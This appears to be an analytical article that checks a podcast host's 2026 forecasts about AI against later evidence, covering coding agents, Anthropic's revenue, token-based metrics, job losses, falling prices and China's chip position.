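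There is no clear sign that any widely used model learned continuously from its users in late 2026. 上海交通大学's *Hello, AI* (2026), a textbook that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 wrote on its release day, 2 September, gives June 2026 as the end of the model's training data. That fits the usual practice of fixing the weights before release, although the model may have had small updates afterwards. Releases have also become more frequent. Mei Tao, founder of the Chinese model company HiDream.ai, said in a November speech reported in 智东西's *智象创始人梅涛演讲* (2026) that new versions had come about every 12 months in 2023 and now came by the week. If a laboratory trained each version on recent use, a series of fixed models would give its customers many of the benefits of online learning.

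Li's prediction is not yet due. He was right about what excited researchers, but a technique can excite them for a long time without working, as his own comparison with fusion implies.

### Coding as the "second act" of AGI

The ninth episode, of 14 April 2026, is available only as a summary, which software apparently wrote. According to the summary, coding was the "second act" of AGI and had put Anthropic in the lead. In this account, coding matters more than other office work because AI laboratories run on code. If models can write it, researchers can try more ideas, which should lead to better models that write still better code.

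There is strong evidence that coding agents do valuable work. Evans put Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $14 billion in February. In July, 智东西's *21亿元押注世界模型，国家队、金融资本、产业资本同时出手* (2026) reported that the figure had grown from $9 billion to $49 billion in six months, or about 33% a month. Not all of that came from programmers, but Guosen Securities' *从全球模型巨头的发展历程，思考模型企业的壁垒与空间* (2026) linked the industry's growth to models crossing a threshold in agentic coding. The brokerage also relayed an estimate that Anthropic would add more annualized revenue than OpenAI in the first quarter, for the first time. Its report came out in March, so others had already noticed the lead Li described.

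Faster coding speeds up research only to the extent that coding was holding it back. If coding takes up a share p of a project's time and AI makes it s times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding takes up half of a project's time and becomes ten times faster, the whole project goes about 1.8 times as fast, or about 3.6 times as fast if coding takes up 80% of the time. The remaining time may be spent waiting for chips to finish an experiment or deciding which experiment is worth running.

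AI can help with those decisions too, if it can do research and not only write code. Mei pointed to OpenAI's release of 377 mathematical results, covering hundreds of open problems, as a sign that models had reached or passed expert level. He also said that releases were coming weekly because AI was already speeding up its own development. Release frequency is a poor measure of research speed, because a weekly release can be minor, but the mathematical results make it hard to argue that models can only carry out other people's ideas.

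It is less clear that the first company to benefit will stay ahead. If better coding gave the leader a growing advantage, the gaps between companies should widen. In MUFG's July rankings the best models were still very close, though votes on chatbot answers may miss differences in difficult programming. Anthropic led on tests of coding tasks lasting several hours, but others were able to follow. *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* put the Chinese company's model behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on those tests.

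### Tokens and operating systems

In the ninth episode Li apparently argued that token use was replacing user numbers as the measure of competition. In December he had compared ChatGPT and Google's Gemini by their monthly and daily users. The new measure makes sense for agents, since a programmer who leaves one running all afternoon counts as one user but may use more tokens than hundreds of people asking for recipes.

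OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many companies' models, offers a partial test of tokens as a measure. Its daily token use rose from about 2 trillion in March 2026 to almost 7 trillion in July, according to 智东西, growth that a count of users could miss. Token counts were less useful for judging who was ahead. Mei cited OpenRouter data that put China's weekly use at 93 trillion tokens by October, 4.16 times the American figure, but China's Zhipu was far behind Anthropic in revenue. Zhipu had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue by July, a tenfold rise in five months, while Anthropic had $49 billion.

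One reason for the mismatch is that OpenRouter's data covers only its own traffic, and large customers often buy directly from a laboratory. Another is that prices differ. In autumn 2026, Willison noted in *110 posts tagged “ai-in-china”* (2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro cost half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5. An agent stuck in a loop also uses many tokens without doing anything useful. Li's claim is partly borne out, because the industry now counts tokens, but token counts have to be considered alongside revenue.

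Li also described models as a new operating system, a claim that is too vague to judge as it stands. An operating system such as Windows gets much of its power from being hard to leave, because programs written for it don't run elsewhere. On OpenRouter, a developer can usually switch models with a small change to the code. The comparison fits better where an agent holds a company's files, permissions and working habits, which are harder to move.

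### The verdict on "the next Google"

In the fifth episode, Li named Anthropic as one of six contenders to become "the next Google". By the ninth, he credited its success to a quite different strategy. Anthropic sold coding tools and agents, mainly to people who wanted work done, and according to Cravath it promised to remain free of advertising. It ran a Super Bowl commercial mocking OpenAI's decision to show ads.

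Li's comparison of ChatGPT and coding to Amazon's early book business, made in the eighth episode, helps explain the change. Selling books gave Amazon customers, warehouses and delivery systems it could use to sell other things. On this view, a laboratory can start with coding and expand into spreadsheets or finance by adding the right data, without becoming the place where people look things up.

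The prediction was wrong because it required all six to join the same race, and Anthropic, one of the most successful, did not. It describes OpenAI fairly well, since OpenAI has a huge consumer audience and has tested advertising. But a listener who used it to choose investments would have looked for the company with the most everyday users and could easily have passed over Anthropic.

### Jobs and falling prices

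Li expected AI to eliminate white-collar jobs and push prices down. He explained his reasoning in the eighth episode, when Zhang asked whether AI could take over enough of the labor market to pay for the investment. Li said it depended on how capable models became and whether AI or people were cheaper, and that the cost comparison ultimately depended on the price of electricity. He was very certain that existing methods could make models smarter than most office workers.

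That view is bold for an episode whose gist includes a call for realism about AGI. In the legible passages, though, the realism appears in Zhang's introduction, as part of her description of the mood of the time, so Li may not have shared it.

Anthropic's revenue shows that companies will pay for AI work, but not how many people it replaces. If an office worker costs $100,000 a year and every dollar of Anthropic's $49 billion replaced a dollar of wages, AI would have replaced 490,000 jobs. If AI did the same work at a tenth of the cost, the same revenue could correspond to 4.9 million jobs. If customers used AI only for work they would otherwise have left undone, it would have replaced none. Finding the actual number would require employment records that separate layoffs caused by AI from those with ordinary causes.

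The evidence of falling prices is stronger within the AI industry, where 智东西 described models becoming more alike and their sellers competing on price. That doesn't show that accounting or legal advice is getting cheaper. Prices will fall more widely only if the firms that use AI pass their savings on to customers. Li gave no date or number for either jobs or prices, so the prediction is too vague to judge right or wrong.

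### China and the risks of AI

The eighth episode's clearest surviving statement on the race with the United States comes from one of the speakers, probably Li, who says that a large part of the podcast's purpose is to encourage Chinese technology companies to buy more chips and give young researchers more chances to use them. This is advocacy rather than a forecast, and it suits an investor in Chinese AI. According to StationLM's summary, Chinese companies' market share had risen to about 20% from at most 5% three years earlier. The summary doesn't specify the market, and its other numerical errors make the figure hard to trust.

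More chips would address only part of the problem that Yao Shunyu of Tencent described on the AGI-Next panel, which Li moderated. According to Geopolitechs, Yao cited chips and the lithography machines that make them, but also business customers' reluctance to pay and a shortage of people willing to bet on entirely new methods. The revenue gap between Zhipu and Anthropic fits his point about customers. The Chinese laboratories were much closer in capability. Willison reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Moonshot's own tests, which may favor Moonshot.

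Unemployment is the only risk to society that clearly appears in the summaries of Li's episodes. He may also have discussed the danger of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals or escaping human control, because StationLM's topic list for the eighth episode includes AI safety and alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. But none of the legible passages include what Li or Zhang said about it, and the topic may be listed only because of a passing description of Anthropic.
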